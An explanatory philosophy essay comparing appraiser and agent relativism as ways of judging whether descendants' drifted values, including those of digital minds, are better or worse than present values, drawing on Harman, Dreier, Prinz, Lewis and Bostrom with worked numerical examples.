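# Appraiser relativism and agent relativism about the values of our descendants

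## What does it mean to judge descendants' values by a relative standard?

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a moral standard, meaning the moral norms and priorities by which a person or group judges acts, values or outcomes. According to a relativist, a person who says "polygamy is wrong" may speak truly relative to one society's standard and falsely relative to another's, and no fact about polygamy independent of every standard would show either society to be right. Philosophers call this metaethical relativism because it concerns the status of moral judgments in general and leaves open which acts to praise or condemn. The rival view, moral objectivism, is that moral judgments are true or false absolutely and that reasonable, well-informed people can sometimes tell which.

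Herodotus and Protagoras both seem to have held some form of moral relativism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers felt little obligation to take a position on it before the twentieth century, when social scientists brought it to prominence. The sociologist William Graham Sumner proposed a version in 1906, students of the anthropologist Franz Boas developed others, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that no one can show that one culture's values are better than another's. The best-known philosophical defenders of relativism since then include Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong.

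Most of this debate compares societies that exist at the same time, but the same puzzle arises between present people and their descendants, meaning those, biological or digital, who come after them and inherit from them. If there is no single true morality, can anyone say that descendants' values are better or worse than those of present people? A relativist can, but only relative to a standard, and must specify whose. An appraiser relativist uses the standard of whoever is judging, and an agent relativist uses the standard of the people being judged.

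### What relativism does not include

The claim that societies disagree deeply about right and wrong is empirical, and it does not entail relativism. An objectivist can accept it, because the disagreements might come from factual or logical mistakes that better-informed people would correct. Someone who rejects that explanation could still avoid relativism by concluding that nobody has moral knowledge, or that moral judgments are neither true nor false. A society's acceptance of a practice also does not show that a moral standard permits it. Stojanovic's *Relativism* makes this point about female genital cutting, and adds that relativism requires only that some moral claims vary in truth between standards, not that every claim, however monstrous, is true by some standard. Wong's theory is relativist in this limited way, since it allows that many moralities are true, but not all.

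Relativism also differs from the duty to tolerate. "People ought to be tolerant" is a moral judgment, so on a relativist view it may be true by one standard and false by another. Moss et al. (2025) found that laypeople see relativists as more tolerant and more empathic, but this perception doesn't show that relativism implies a duty to tolerate.

In judging descendants' values, the confusion most likely to cause trouble is between relativism and a single principle that requires different acts in different circumstances. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives two examples. Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary ought not, because Jack borrowed the money and Mary did not. Jack ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. A principle about debts explains the first difference, and a principle about following local traffic rules explains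 the second. For Harman, relativism about what people ought to do requires that two people face different moral demands, and that no shared demand, together with the differences in their situations, explains this. Tilley (1995), in *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, calls the kind of variation in Harman's examples "situational relativism" and regards it as uncontentious.

Much of what would look strange in the far future may reflect different circumstances rather than different principles. For example, descendants who can restore any mind from a backup might treat switching a mind off about as lightly as people today treat general anaesthesia. They may still hold their ancestors' principle that one should not destroy a mind, but in their world, switching a mind off does not destroy it.

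### Value drift

Value drift is change over time in the values that a population acts on, whatever causes it. The entry *Value drift* on the forum LessWrong applies the phrase to a single person or AI system whose goals change, often in ways nobody intended. The population sense is wider because a population's values can change even when no member's values do, as old members die and new ones arrive with other priorities. Among digital agents (software minds or AI systems that act on goals, and that someone can copy, edit or run at different speeds), this could happen in an afternoon. If an employer makes a thousand copies of each agent that does not mind being switched off and one copy of each agent that does, the balance of values in the population shifts greatly, though no agent's own values have changed.

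*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) illustrates how a population's values can be distorted even when few individuals change theirs. It reports on simulated societies in which personas played by language models talk to one another over many conversations, and it compares each persona's value position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of the personas run on GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those run on Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Yet the spread of values across the simulated population was badly distorted and did not match the large moderate group in the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe. The paper does not present the simulation as a model of how human values evolve, so the result is not a forecast, but it does show why counting the individuals whose values changed is a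 poor way to measure what has happened to a population.

The economist Robin Hanson expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in an essay on AI risk, human values have already changed dramatically, mostly through competition, accident, and economic and technological change, and only a little through rational reflection. Hanson expects this process to continue and intensify with or without AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he responds to people who fear that future AIs in particular will have worthless values. He argues that the structure of their argument applies to any descendants whom training or natural selection has changed.

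Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by the present. The example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. Suppose someone could persuade him that slavery is wrong by explaining why. Then abolition moved the world toward his reflective standard, meaning the standard he would hold after full information and careful thought, and his earlier view was a mistake by that standard. Relativists and objectivists can agree about that case. But suppose Aristotle heard every argument, got every fact right, and still objected to abolition. An objectivist will insist that somebody must be wrong about morality itself, while a relativist will say that there may be no error on either side.

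This second possibility makes the question about descendants hard. Their values may differ from present values without their having made any mistake, and anyone who calls their values worse in that case needs a standard to judge them by. If the values differed only because descendants had forgotten something or reasoned badly, pointing out the mistake would be sufficient criticism.

### Two rules for choosing the standard

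Stojanovic compares moral relativism with relativism about motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot across the river and in motion relative to the Sun, so whether it is moving has no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference. Stojanovic notes that general relativist theories can leave the moral frame unspecified. A particular ethical theory has to specify one, and appraiser and agent relativism do this differently.

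Let S be a person who makes a judgment about an act, and let A be the one who performs the act.

- **Appraiser relativism:** S's judgment that the act is right is true if and only if the act accords with the standard of S. S's judgment that it is wrong is true if and only if the act conflicts with the standard of S.
- **Agent relativism:** S's judgment that the act is right is true if and only if the act accords with the standard of A. S's judgment that it is wrong is true if and only if the act conflicts with the standard of A.

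These two rules follow Tilley's *Cultural Relativism* (2000), which takes their names from a 1976 paper by the philosopher David Lyons. A textbook chapter, *Moral relativism* (2011), calls appraiser relativism "speaker relativism". The main change here is to use "standard" where Tilley writes of cultural norms. By norms he means socially approved habits, which ties right and wrong very closely to whatever a culture currently approves. A standard may belong to an individual or a group, and it may be the holder's current standard or their reflective one. Neither rule specifies which of these to use, and the choice can reverse a verdict.

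Suppose present people forbid ending a conscious mind without its consent. Their digital descendants run many copies of themselves and think it is right to end a copy when its task is done, whether or not the copy agrees. One descendant makes a copy of itself to draft a contract and, once the contract is drafted, ends the copy without asking it.

For the case to test relativism, we have to assume that everyone involved knows the copy was conscious and did not consent, and that nobody has reasoned badly. If the descendants believed instead that consent given by the original before copying carries over to the copy, they might share the present-day principle entirely and differ only about what counts as consent. The case would then be much closer to Harman's debtors and drivers. Under the assumptions above, the two groups disagree about whether a conscious mind's consent to its own ending matters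 when its work is finished.

Suppose a present-day engineer had the same technology and did the same thing. That gives two possible actors and two possible judges. The table shows whether the judgment "that was wrong" is true for each combination of actor and judge.

| Who judges | A present person ended the copy | A descendant ended the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Present person | Appraiser relativism: true. Agent relativism: true. | Appraiser relativism: true. Agent relativism: false. |
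| Descendant | Appraiser relativism: false. Agent relativism: true. | Appraiser relativism: false. Agent relativism: false. |

The two views agree when judge and actor share a standard, and disagree only in the two mixed cells. The top right cell, in which present people judge their descendants, has the same structure as Tilley's example. In that example, Ruth does something that her culture's norms allow but Ravi's do not, and Ravi calls it wrong. His judgment is true according to appraiser relativism, which applies his culture's norms, but false according to agent relativism, which applies hers.

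In the bottom left cell, a descendant judges the engineer. The engineer did nothing wrong by the descendant's own standard, so on appraiser relativism a descendant who condemned the engineer would speak falsely. On agent relativism the condemnation would be true, because the engineer broke the standard of the engineer's own time. Agent relativism therefore does not simply favour the future or leniency, since it can require descendants to condemn an act that they themselves perform every day with a clear conscience.

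As the table shows, the verdict under appraiser relativism changes with the judge but not with the actor, while under agent relativism the reverse is true. Appraiser relativism therefore allows two people to give opposite verdicts on the same act and both be correct. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* (2009), this is why Lyons thought it more exposed than agent relativism to a charge of incoherence.

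### Acts, values and whole futures

Lyons drew the distinction for acts, and Tilley's rules also cover acts and types of act. The question about descendants is broader because it concerns their values, and often the entire future in which they live. For simplicity, Tilley excludes comparisons between the customs of whole peoples from his definition of cultural relativism, though he grants that most relativists mean their thesis to cover many statements of that kind. Extending the two rules to such statements takes some work.

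Judging one act does not settle how to judge the values behind it. Suppose the descendants who end the copy have also given up war and all cruelty to animals. A present person can condemn the ending of the copy and still wonder whether the descendants' values are, taken together, better than present ones. Appraiser relativism extends to this question fairly naturally: the judgment that the descendants' values are better is true if they are better overall by the present person's standard. But besides sorting acts into right and wrong, that standard must then include priorities for weighing the ending of copies against the absence of war. Many people's standards may be vague about this or not address it.

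Agent relativism is harder than appraiser relativism to extend from acts to values. An act can fail to meet its agent's standard, but the standard of people who hold a set of values more or less is that set of values, so their values seem to meet it trivially. An agent relativist who wants a less trivial answer needs a standard that can differ from the values being judged, perhaps the one their holders would accept on reflection rather than the one they hold now.

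A whole future differs from its inhabitants' values because it also includes luck, scarcity and suffering that nobody chose, so descendants with admirable values could live in a terrible future. A future also has no single agent, so an agent relativist might turn to the standard of its inhabitants. But in the example the copies are inhabitants too, and a copy about to end against its will may not share the majority's view of the practice. In a starker case that Carlsmith describes, present people set in motion a future filled with beings who want to maximise suffering. Those beings will be glad that nobody steered history toward different values, but from a present perspective their future is a horror. Anyone who calls that future good or bad has to say whose perspective they are judging from.

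Setting such a future in motion, however, is an act of present people. An agent relativist judges that act by present people's standard, even if she would judge everything the descendants later do by the descendants' standard.

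## What follows if those who judge use their own standards?

Appraiser relativism is the more common of the two views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, present people judge the ending of the copy by their own standard. Francén Olinder (2016), in *Some Varieties of Metaethical Relativism*, surveys versions of it under the name "appraiser-standard relativism" and counts anyone who makes a moral judgment or assesses someone else's as an appraiser. The survey treats the objections from disagreement and from the view's counterintuitive verdicts as the most pressing. Among the view's defenders, James Dreier starts from the way moral judgments motivate people, and Jesse Prinz starts from the emotions behind those judgments.

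### Dreier's argument from motivation

People who sincerely judge that eating meat is wrong usually have some motive to avoid it. According to internalism, this is because accepting a moral judgment logically requires having a motivating reason. In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), Dreier argues that since the connection is conceptual, a theory of what it is to accept a moral claim must explain it. He thinks the best explanation is a form of relativism he calls speaker relativism.

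On a very simple relativist view, "eating meat is wrong" means "I disapprove of eating meat". This explains a speaker's motive to avoid eating meat well enough when the speaker does disapprove of it. But people can be mistaken about their own attitudes. Suikkanen explains in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* that a speaker whose claim was false would be reporting disapproval they did not feel, and so would lack the corresponding motive. Yet false moral beliefs seem to motivate people just as much as true ones.

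In Dreier's theory, by contrast, "wrong" follows a rule, as "here" does. "Here" refers to the place where someone says it, and "wrong" refers to whatever property the speaker's moral attitudes single out. Suikkanen illustrates this with Peter, a utilitarian, and Julia, a virtue ethicist. When Peter says that eating meat is wrong, he means that it fails to maximise happiness. When Julia says it, she means that a fully virtuous person would not do it. Neither is talking about attitudes, though their attitudes explain why the word picks out a different property for each of them.

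Many people could believe that an act fails to maximise happiness and not care. But to think the act is wrong, Peter has to understand the rule for using the word "wrong", and so has to take the word to refer to a property that his own motivating attitudes have selected. Without those attitudes, he would hesitate to use the word at all. This explains his motive whether his judgment is true or false.

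Someone who thinks a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and be entirely unmoved will reject internalism, the argument's first premise. Those who accept internalism can still choose expressivism over relativism. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes instead of reporting facts, which also explains why the judgments motivate. But relativists handle complex sentences more easily. "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses no disapproval of lying, but a relativist can build its meaning from the truth conditions of its parts, as with any other conditional. Relativism, however, implies that the present person and the descendant who argue about the copy are ascribing different properties to the act, which makes it hard to explain how they disagree. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, concedes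 that part of this problem remains unsolved.

### Prinz's argument from emotion

Prinz (2007), in *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, argues that the wrongness of an act consists in people's being disposed to have certain emotions towards it, and that culture instils these emotions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it.
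2. An act is wrong, for a given observer, if and only if the observer has that sentiment towards it.
3. Observers often have conflicting sentiments about the same act, and neither facts nor reasoning need bring them together.
4. So "it is wrong" can be true when one person says it, and "it is right" can be true when another does.

Prinz uses "sentiment" to mean a standing disposition to feel anger or disgust when others do something and guilt or shame when one does it oneself. Someone who is disgusted by the idea of eating cow tongue, but would feel no shame at having eaten it, has no moral objection to it.

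Prinz collects the evidence for the first step in *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates*. In one experiment, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz gave people a bitter drink and found that their moral judgments became more severe. Eskine then gave the drink to other people but warned them not to let the feelings it caused affect their judgments. They judged considerably less severely than a control group, which suggests that people who discount their emotions find it harder to see things as wrong. Prinz acknowledges that this does not show that moral judgment disappears without emotion, since nobody can suppress emotion completely. He adds evidence from psychopaths, who lack guilt and notoriously fail to appreciate what is wrong with their actions.

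Even if the first step is right, the second does not follow from it. People judge whether a bath is hot by how it feels, but the temperature of the water does not consist in their feelings. Prinz tries to support the second step by arguing that nothing besides people's own standards could make moral judgments true. In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* (2011), he rejects three alternatives: divine commands, because believers do not agree on them; human nature, because it might include innate values that nobody should follow; and reason, because it can reveal an inconsistency among someone's values but cannot determine which of them to drop. An objectivist will probably find the argument against reason too quick, since much of the dispute is about whether reason can do more than this.

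The third step depends on disagreements that nobody can resolve, and these are weaker evidence for relativism than they seem. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* imagines two people, Janice and John, making opposite guesses about whether the population of Vancouver Island was odd or even at an exact second a thousand years ago. No surviving evidence could settle the question, but one of them is right. Prinz would answer that observation could in principle have settled a population count, whereas morality has no recognised test of that kind. That may be so, but then the absence of a test and the failure of every proposed one are what support relativism, and the persistence of the disagreement adds little.

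If Prinz is right about where values come from, the harder version of the Aristotle case, in which he hears every argument and still objects to abolition, may be common. Prinz thinks Western slavery ended because industrialisation brought in a wage economy, and arguments against it took hold only once social conditions had changed. Descendants who grow up under a different economy, with different rewards and punishments in childhood, could then end up with different basic values without anyone having reasoned badly. Prinz accepts that such changes never make values more true. They can make values more consistent, or better at keeping a society stable, but whether those count as improvements again depends on whose standard is used.

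### Why a change in values need not be a loss

An appraiser relativist need not regard every departure from present values as a decline. Present people judge the future by their own standard, but that standard does not have to require their descendants to resemble them.

Suppose two futures are possible. In future A, automated caretakers keep everyone healthy and comfortable but make most of the important decisions. In future B, people run their own affairs, often badly. On a scale from 0 to 10, A scores 9 for welfare and 3 for autonomy, while B scores 4 for welfare and 9 for autonomy. Present people give welfare a weight of 0.6 and autonomy a weight of 0.4. Their descendants, whichever future they live in, give welfare a weight of 0.3 and autonomy a weight of 0.7. So those who live in A resent having so little say, and only those who live in B endorse their own future.

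| Standard | Future A | Future B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present weights | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 | A |
| Descendants' weights | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 | B |
| Present weights, plus one point if inhabitants endorse their future | 6.6 | 6.0 + 1 = 7.0 | B |

By the present weights alone, a drift in values that leads descendants to choose B over A lowers the total by 0.6 points. But if the present world scores 5 on both measures, it totals 5.0, and both futures are still better than today. By those weights, someone who says that drift "made things worse" is right if they mean that the future is worse than it could have been, but wrong if they mean that it is worse than today.

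The third row of the table uses a present standard that includes some respect for what future people think of their own lives. By this standard, B is better than A. Present people still multiply welfare by 0.6 and autonomy by 0.4, so they have not adopted their descendants' weights. They have only counted endorsement as one more good, and any bonus above 0.6 points would have put B ahead.

Someone today might rank futures solely by whether their inhabitants endorse them. That person would defer completely to our descendants, but would do so because of their own present standard. Someone else might value the survival of present customs for its own sake and count every departure from them as a loss. Appraiser relativism is compatible with either attitude, so whether it condemns a particular change depends on what the judge values.

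Counting endorsement is risky because people can come to endorse almost anything. The beings in Carlsmith's example who want to maximise suffering would endorse their future. But if that future scores 0 on welfare and 0 on autonomy, the point for endorsement raises its total only to 1.0, far below A or B. Someone who worries that one point is still too much might award it only if the endorsement is well informed, or only if nobody engineered it.

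### The standard held now or the one held on reflection

So far the present weights have been the ones people happen to use now. But people might change those weights if they learned more about life under the caretakers, or noticed that they gave autonomy little weight only because they had never lacked it. Suppose that on reflection they would weight welfare and autonomy equally. Then A scores 6.0 and B scores 6.5, so B wins without any bonus for endorsement. B wins whenever the weight on welfare is below 6/11, or about 0.55, so a small correction to the present weights would be enough.

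The judge's standard could be the one they hold now or the one they would hold on reflection. As Suikkanen notes, older versions of relativism mostly use people's actual attitudes. Dreier's 2009 paper allows either, because it takes the speaker's "wrong" to pick out a property of actions that the speaker disapproves of, or would disapprove of under idealised conditions. The current standard is easier to know and more closely tied to what people are motivated to do. But if a judge's current standard always counts, a verdict that rests on a confusion within that standard is as good as any other. On the reflective standard, present people can be wrong about which future is better, and they usually talk as if they can be. However, they may not know what their reflective standard is, and may not feel motivated to do what it recommends.

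The philosopher David Lewis worked out a theory of this second kind in 1989. According to the summary of its reprint, *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), something is a value because we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, states the theory for a single person, whose values are whatever that person would want to want if they were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. "Want to want" matters because people often have desires they would rather not have. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish the craving would go away. The cigarette is then not a value on this theory, however strong the craving.

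Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to argue that people can welcome a posthuman future (one whose inhabitants have much greater capacities than human beings) without giving up their current values. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human friendships or philosophy, and human beings may similarly be unable to appreciate some of what posthumans could experience. Nobody today wants those experiences, or even wants to want them, because nobody is acquainted with them. But if people today would want to want them once perfectly acquainted with them, then on Lewis's theory the experiences are already values for people today, because of dispositions those people already have.

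If our descendants devote their lives to something that people today find pointless, their values may have drifted, or they may have found something that people today would also value if they could understand it. An observer today could find it very hard to tell which.

Bostrom claims only that some posthuman goods may be values for people now, and Lewis's theory could also count against a posthuman future. If present people were perfectly acquainted with a life of effortless bliss, they might not want to want it, even though it sounds appealing in outline. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects Bostrom's broader case that posthuman life would be better than human life. Someone could agree with Vaccari and still accept the narrower point that people's values can extend beyond what they currently understand.

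A harder problem is how the idealised judge could become perfectly acquainted with posthuman goods. Bostrom says that people today lack the faculties for it, so the judge would need new ones. If the only way to know what some digital form of experience is like is to install a circuit, and that circuit also makes anyone who has it crave the experience and approve of the craving, then the judge will want to want it. This would show what the circuit does, but very little about the dispositions the person had before. Heroin raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because trying it teaches someone what it is like and may also create a taste for it. A reflective standard is useful for judging drift only if one can separate learning about a good from acquiring new values in some other way, and it is not obvious that anyone could do this in the most alien cases.

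Lewis also uses "we" in his definition, and in his summary he asks who "we" are. Present people might not all respond alike even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this possible nonconvergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If half of present people would settle on a welfare weight of 0.6 and the other half on 0.5, the first half would prefer A and the second half B. There would then be no single reflective standard of the present for descendants to meet. An appraiser relativist can refer instead to each person's standard, or to a smaller group's, but must then explain whose values they mean when they say that the future is better or worse "by our values".

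### Fixing "our values" to a time

The phrase "our values" is also ambiguous about time. "In 2060 our mayor will be forty" could be about the current mayor or whoever is mayor then. Similarly, "the future will go well by our values" could refer to the values people have now or the values people will have then.

On the second reading, value drift can never count as a loss. Suppose people's weights shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7, and they choose B. If "our values" now means the new weights, B scores 7.5 and A only 4.8, so their choice looks like a success. If the weights had shifted the other way and led people to choose A, that would have looked like a success too. An earthquake could still make things worse, and so could a failure to get what people by then wanted. But a change in values would always be judged by the new values, and by that standard they would always be the right ones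 to have.

A present speaker who wants to say that drift can be a loss must therefore use "our values" to mean the values of their own time. If present people took a drug that removed their objection to ending conscious copies without consent, they would no longer call the practice wrong. But the practice would still be wrong by the standard they have now, which gives them a reason to refuse the drug.

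Dreier's kind of theory allows this. Suikkanen explains how its defenders answer the objection that relativism would make boiling babies alive right if people approved of it. A speaker's actual attitudes fix which property "wrong" refers to, and the speaker then looks for that property in every situation under discussion, including those where the speaker has different attitudes. If boiling babies has the property, it is wrong even in an imagined world where everyone approves of it. The same reasoning applies to a real future whose inhabitants approve of something the speaker condemns.

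The philosopher Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, finds it bizarre that the moral quality of an assault should depend on what someone in another time and place thinks, and not fundamentally on the attacker and the victim. A relativist may reply that present people can explain why the assault is wrong by pointing to what it does to the victim, without mentioning themselves. But the relativist also has to admit that someone with a very different standard could call the same assault right and speak truly. Lewis was uneasy about a similar consequence. In his summary, he denies that his theory implies that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort".

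Each speaker's "our values" refers to the values of that speaker's own time, so a descendant who uses the phrase is referring to the values of the descendant's time. Fixing the phrase to a time therefore does not make one year's values authoritative for everyone. If instead everyone's moral claims, in every century, were true or false by the standard of people alive in 2026, descendants who called B better than A would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism* points out that a view of this kind is not relativism. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", morality would depend on someone's attitudes, but two speakers who gave opposite verdicts could not both be right. The same would be true if "good" meant "people alive in 2026 approve of it".

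Present people can still change their minds if "our values" is fixed to the present. If the relevant standard is their reflective one, they can find out that they have been applying it badly. But they cannot treat a change as an improvement merely because they will approve of it once it has happened.

### Is it arbitrary to prefer one's own standard?

People who prefer A to B by their own weights know that they would probably have preferred B if they had been born among their descendants. As relativists, they may also believe that no fact independent of every standard favours their weights. Giving preference to their own standard can then look arbitrary, like supporting a football team because one grew up near its stadium.

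The usual reply is that a judge has no other standard to judge with. Suppose a present person is troubled that their standard depends on when they were born, and tries to be impartial by averaging the two sets of weights. Welfare then gets 0.45 and autonomy 0.55, so A scores 5.7, B scores 6.75, and B is better. But the decision to average reflects a commitment to treating the two generations equally, and that commitment is part of the judge's own standard. A decision to defer entirely to the descendants would also rest on the judge's own standard.

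The reply is a little too strong, because judges can work out what other standards imply. A present person can calculate that B scores 7.5 by the descendants' weights, just as an anthropologist can report what a culture forbids without sharing its morality. But the present person cannot infer that B is better from the fact that it is better by the descendants' standard without giving that standard some weight. Anyone who makes this inference has accepted some principle about when other people's standards matter.

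The reply also doesn't justify favouring oneself, because judging by one's own standard is different from having a standard that favours oneself. Judging by one's own standard may be unavoidable, but favouring oneself is a moral choice that people can criticise, including by appeal to other things they value. Lewis was willing to defend a good deal of partiality. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) reports that he described his view as "subjectivism with bells and whistles" and thought that moral aims are properly egocentric, in a broad sense that includes concern for one's family, country or planet. Another relativist could hold a standard that counts a stranger in the distant future as much as a neighbour. Both would be judging by their own standards, and each could find the other's morality badly wrong.

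The comparison with a football team is also partly misleading. Someone who prefers A need not do so because the weights are "ours". Their reason can be that people in A live without much of the pain and sickness found in B, which is a reason about the people in A. The weights came from a particular upbringing, but so did the ability to read, and that doesn't make what someone learns by reading arbitrary. An objectivist will answer that reading puts people in touch with facts that exist independently of them, and that on the relativist's view there is no corresponding moral fact. The relativist has to concede this. The reasons for preferring A carry their present weight only by the present standard, and a descendant who prefers B can give reasons that are just as good by another standard.

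The two may still find something to discuss. Prinz points out that people with different values often overlap enough to argue from common ground. Here both value welfare and autonomy and differ only about how much each matters. If someone showed them how to reach a future that scored 9 on both, they would agree that it was better than either A or B.

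## What follows if descendants are judged by their own standards?

An agent relativist judges the ending of the copy by the descendants' standard, which allows it, and so concludes that the descendants have done nothing wrong. According to *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism*, appraiser relativists usually start from moral disagreements that nobody can resolve, while agent relativists are puzzled by the idea that someone could have an obligation that nothing could motivate them to fulfil. Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, defines agent relativism as the view that a person's moral requirements depend on that person's desires or interests.

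Harman gave a much-discussed argument of this kind in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) and revised it in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978).

### Inner judgments

Harman's relativism covers only what he calls inner judgments. These are judgments that someone morally ought to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. Calling a person evil or an institution unjust is not an inner judgment.

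Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life and happiness. The fact that an action would injure people gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman finds it odd to say that these beings ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. People would fight back and regard them as terrible enemies. But saying that they ought to spare us would wrongly imply that they give our interests some weight.

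Harman thinks the same is true of some human beings. An employee of Murder, Incorporated, has learned from childhood to honour "the family" and despise everyone else. His bosses send him to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt, and any moral argument against it would only make him laugh. Harman also thinks "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak, because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of moral considerations. The enormity of the crime doesn't explain the weakness, since Stalin also killed millions, yet someone who believes that Stalin dreaded the killing and went ahead in anguish to prevent something worse can naturally say that he ought not to have done it. On that account, moral considerations could have moved Stalin.

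Harman gets from these examples to relativism in four steps:

1. To say that someone morally ought to do something implies that they have reasons to do it, and that the speaker endorses those reasons.
2. Such reasons come from the person's own goals, desires or intentions. Being rational is not enough to supply them.
3. In the moral case, they come from an intention to keep an agreement on the understanding that others will keep it too.
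4. So the moral "ought" does not apply to people outside the agreement.

He writes the judgment as Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the act that A has the best reasons to do. Every theory needs something like C. For example, considering that you made a promise, you ought to go to the meeting, but considering that you are the only surviving relative, you ought to go to the funeral. The relativism comes from M. In the copy case, A is the descendant, D is letting the copy continue, and M is the descendant's intention to keep an agreement that does not protect copies. Given M, it is false that the descendant ought to have let the copy continue.

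The agreement in the third step is tacit. A group has an agreement, in Harman's sense, when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same. Harman offers the hypothesis that morality comes from such an agreement, and supports it with a puzzle. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others, although doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. If morality came from sympathy alone, it would be hard to see why avoiding harm matters so much more than helping. Tacit bargaining between people of unequal power would explain the difference. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose by a demanding rule of mutual aid, so they agree only to a weak one.

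In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky doubts this explanation. He reports Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor person would gain little from a pact not to harm someone weak but rich. Lomasky adds that self-interested rich people would refuse even a weak duty to help, and that a theory of individual rights explains the difference between harming and not helping without any bargain.

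An agent relativist can give up the bargain and keep the rest of Harman's view. In the 1978 paper, Harman assumes only that a moral demand applies to people who accept it, or who would accept it but for ignorance of nonmoral facts, a failure to think something through, or a nonmoral mental defect such as confusion. Legal demands, by contrast, apply to everyone in a territory, whether or not they have any reason to obey. Harman then argues that people can differ in what they accept "all the way down". For example, the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi did not accept as strong a demand against making animals suffer as middle-class Americans did, and Harman sees no sign that this was due to ignorance or bad reasoning.

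### Does "ought" imply a motive?

Lomasky agrees that it is odd to tell the hired killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but thinks the remark is pointless rather than senseless. It would be senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to reasons, whereas the killer can respond to some. If someone told him, "You have a job to do, so you ought to kill Ortcutt," he would agree, and if that sentence makes sense, so should its denial. Saying "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" could even be useful to a third person who wondered whether the killer was bound by his promise to his bosses.

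Nearly everything present people say about distant descendants is like this last remark, because they can only say it to each other. Condemning the ending of copies might change what an engineer builds next year, though it will not change the mind of anyone born 500 years from now. So if Lomasky is right about why Harman's examples sound odd, those examples give little reason to stop saying what distant descendants ought to do.

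Harman could answer that a remark about the killer can be useful to a third person and still be false. It is false if "ought" implies a reason that could motivate the killer. Critics have long replied that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason could move someone to act, while a justifying reason supports the claim that they ought to act, whether or not it moves them. The beings from outer space could then have a justifying reason to spare us without any motive to do so. Tilley notes that this objection has been common since 1958 and that many philosophers think it damages the case for agent relativism. Harman replies that nobody has given independent evidence of the ambiguity. He also thinks that appealing to justifying reasons is circular. People who think they ought to help someone think they have reasons to help, but if those are merely reasons for thinking that they ought to help,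 citing them explains nothing.

The reply challenges critics to say what justifying reasons are. In his MIT thesis, Streiffer proposes that reasons depend on the ways in which an action can be good or bad, which could explain why everyone always has a reason to do what morality requires. He concedes that some of the distinctions this relies on still need a theoretical defence. Harman assumes without argument that rationality alone cannot supply moral motives, which a follower of Kant would deny. Some relativists also disagree with Harman, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wong as a critic of the link between obligation and motive. For someone who rejects that link, descendants' inability to care about copies does not show that they have no obligation to them.

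### Why Harman's view is a mixture

Pure agent relativism refers only to the standard of the person who acts. Harman's 1975 view also refers to the speaker, because a speaker who makes an inner judgment endorses the agent's reasons and assumes that the audience does too. The speaker, agent and audience must all share the attitudes that Harman calls M. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore describes his position as combining agent and appraiser relativism. A later note by Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, is closer to the pure form. It defines the moral framework that applies to a person as a set of demands that the person has strong reasons to follow, and does not mention the speaker.

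When a present person condemns a descendant who has different standards, appraiser and agent relativists disagree about whether that person speaks truly. According to Harman's 1978 paper, it is a misuse of language to judge agents by a morality they do not accept, so the present person should not make the judgment at all. According to agent relativism, a descendant who condemns the present-day engineer speaks truly, but the descendant does not share the engineer's standard. For Harman, the descendant can therefore only describe what the engineer's morality requires without endorsing it, like someone who says that, as a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, but who plans to hit back.

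How many descendants we could not make inner judgments about depends partly on how remote they are. Discussing slave-owning societies, Harman says that inner judgments become less appropriate the more remote people are, and the harder it is to see our agreement as a later stage of theirs. The same presumably applies to future people. Our grandchildren will inherit most of our agreement, but people 10,000 years from now might inherit almost none of it. Harman also notes that parents sometimes make inner judgments about children who do not yet have the relevant motives, in order to give them those motives. Present people can do this with successors they raise or train, but not with remote ones.

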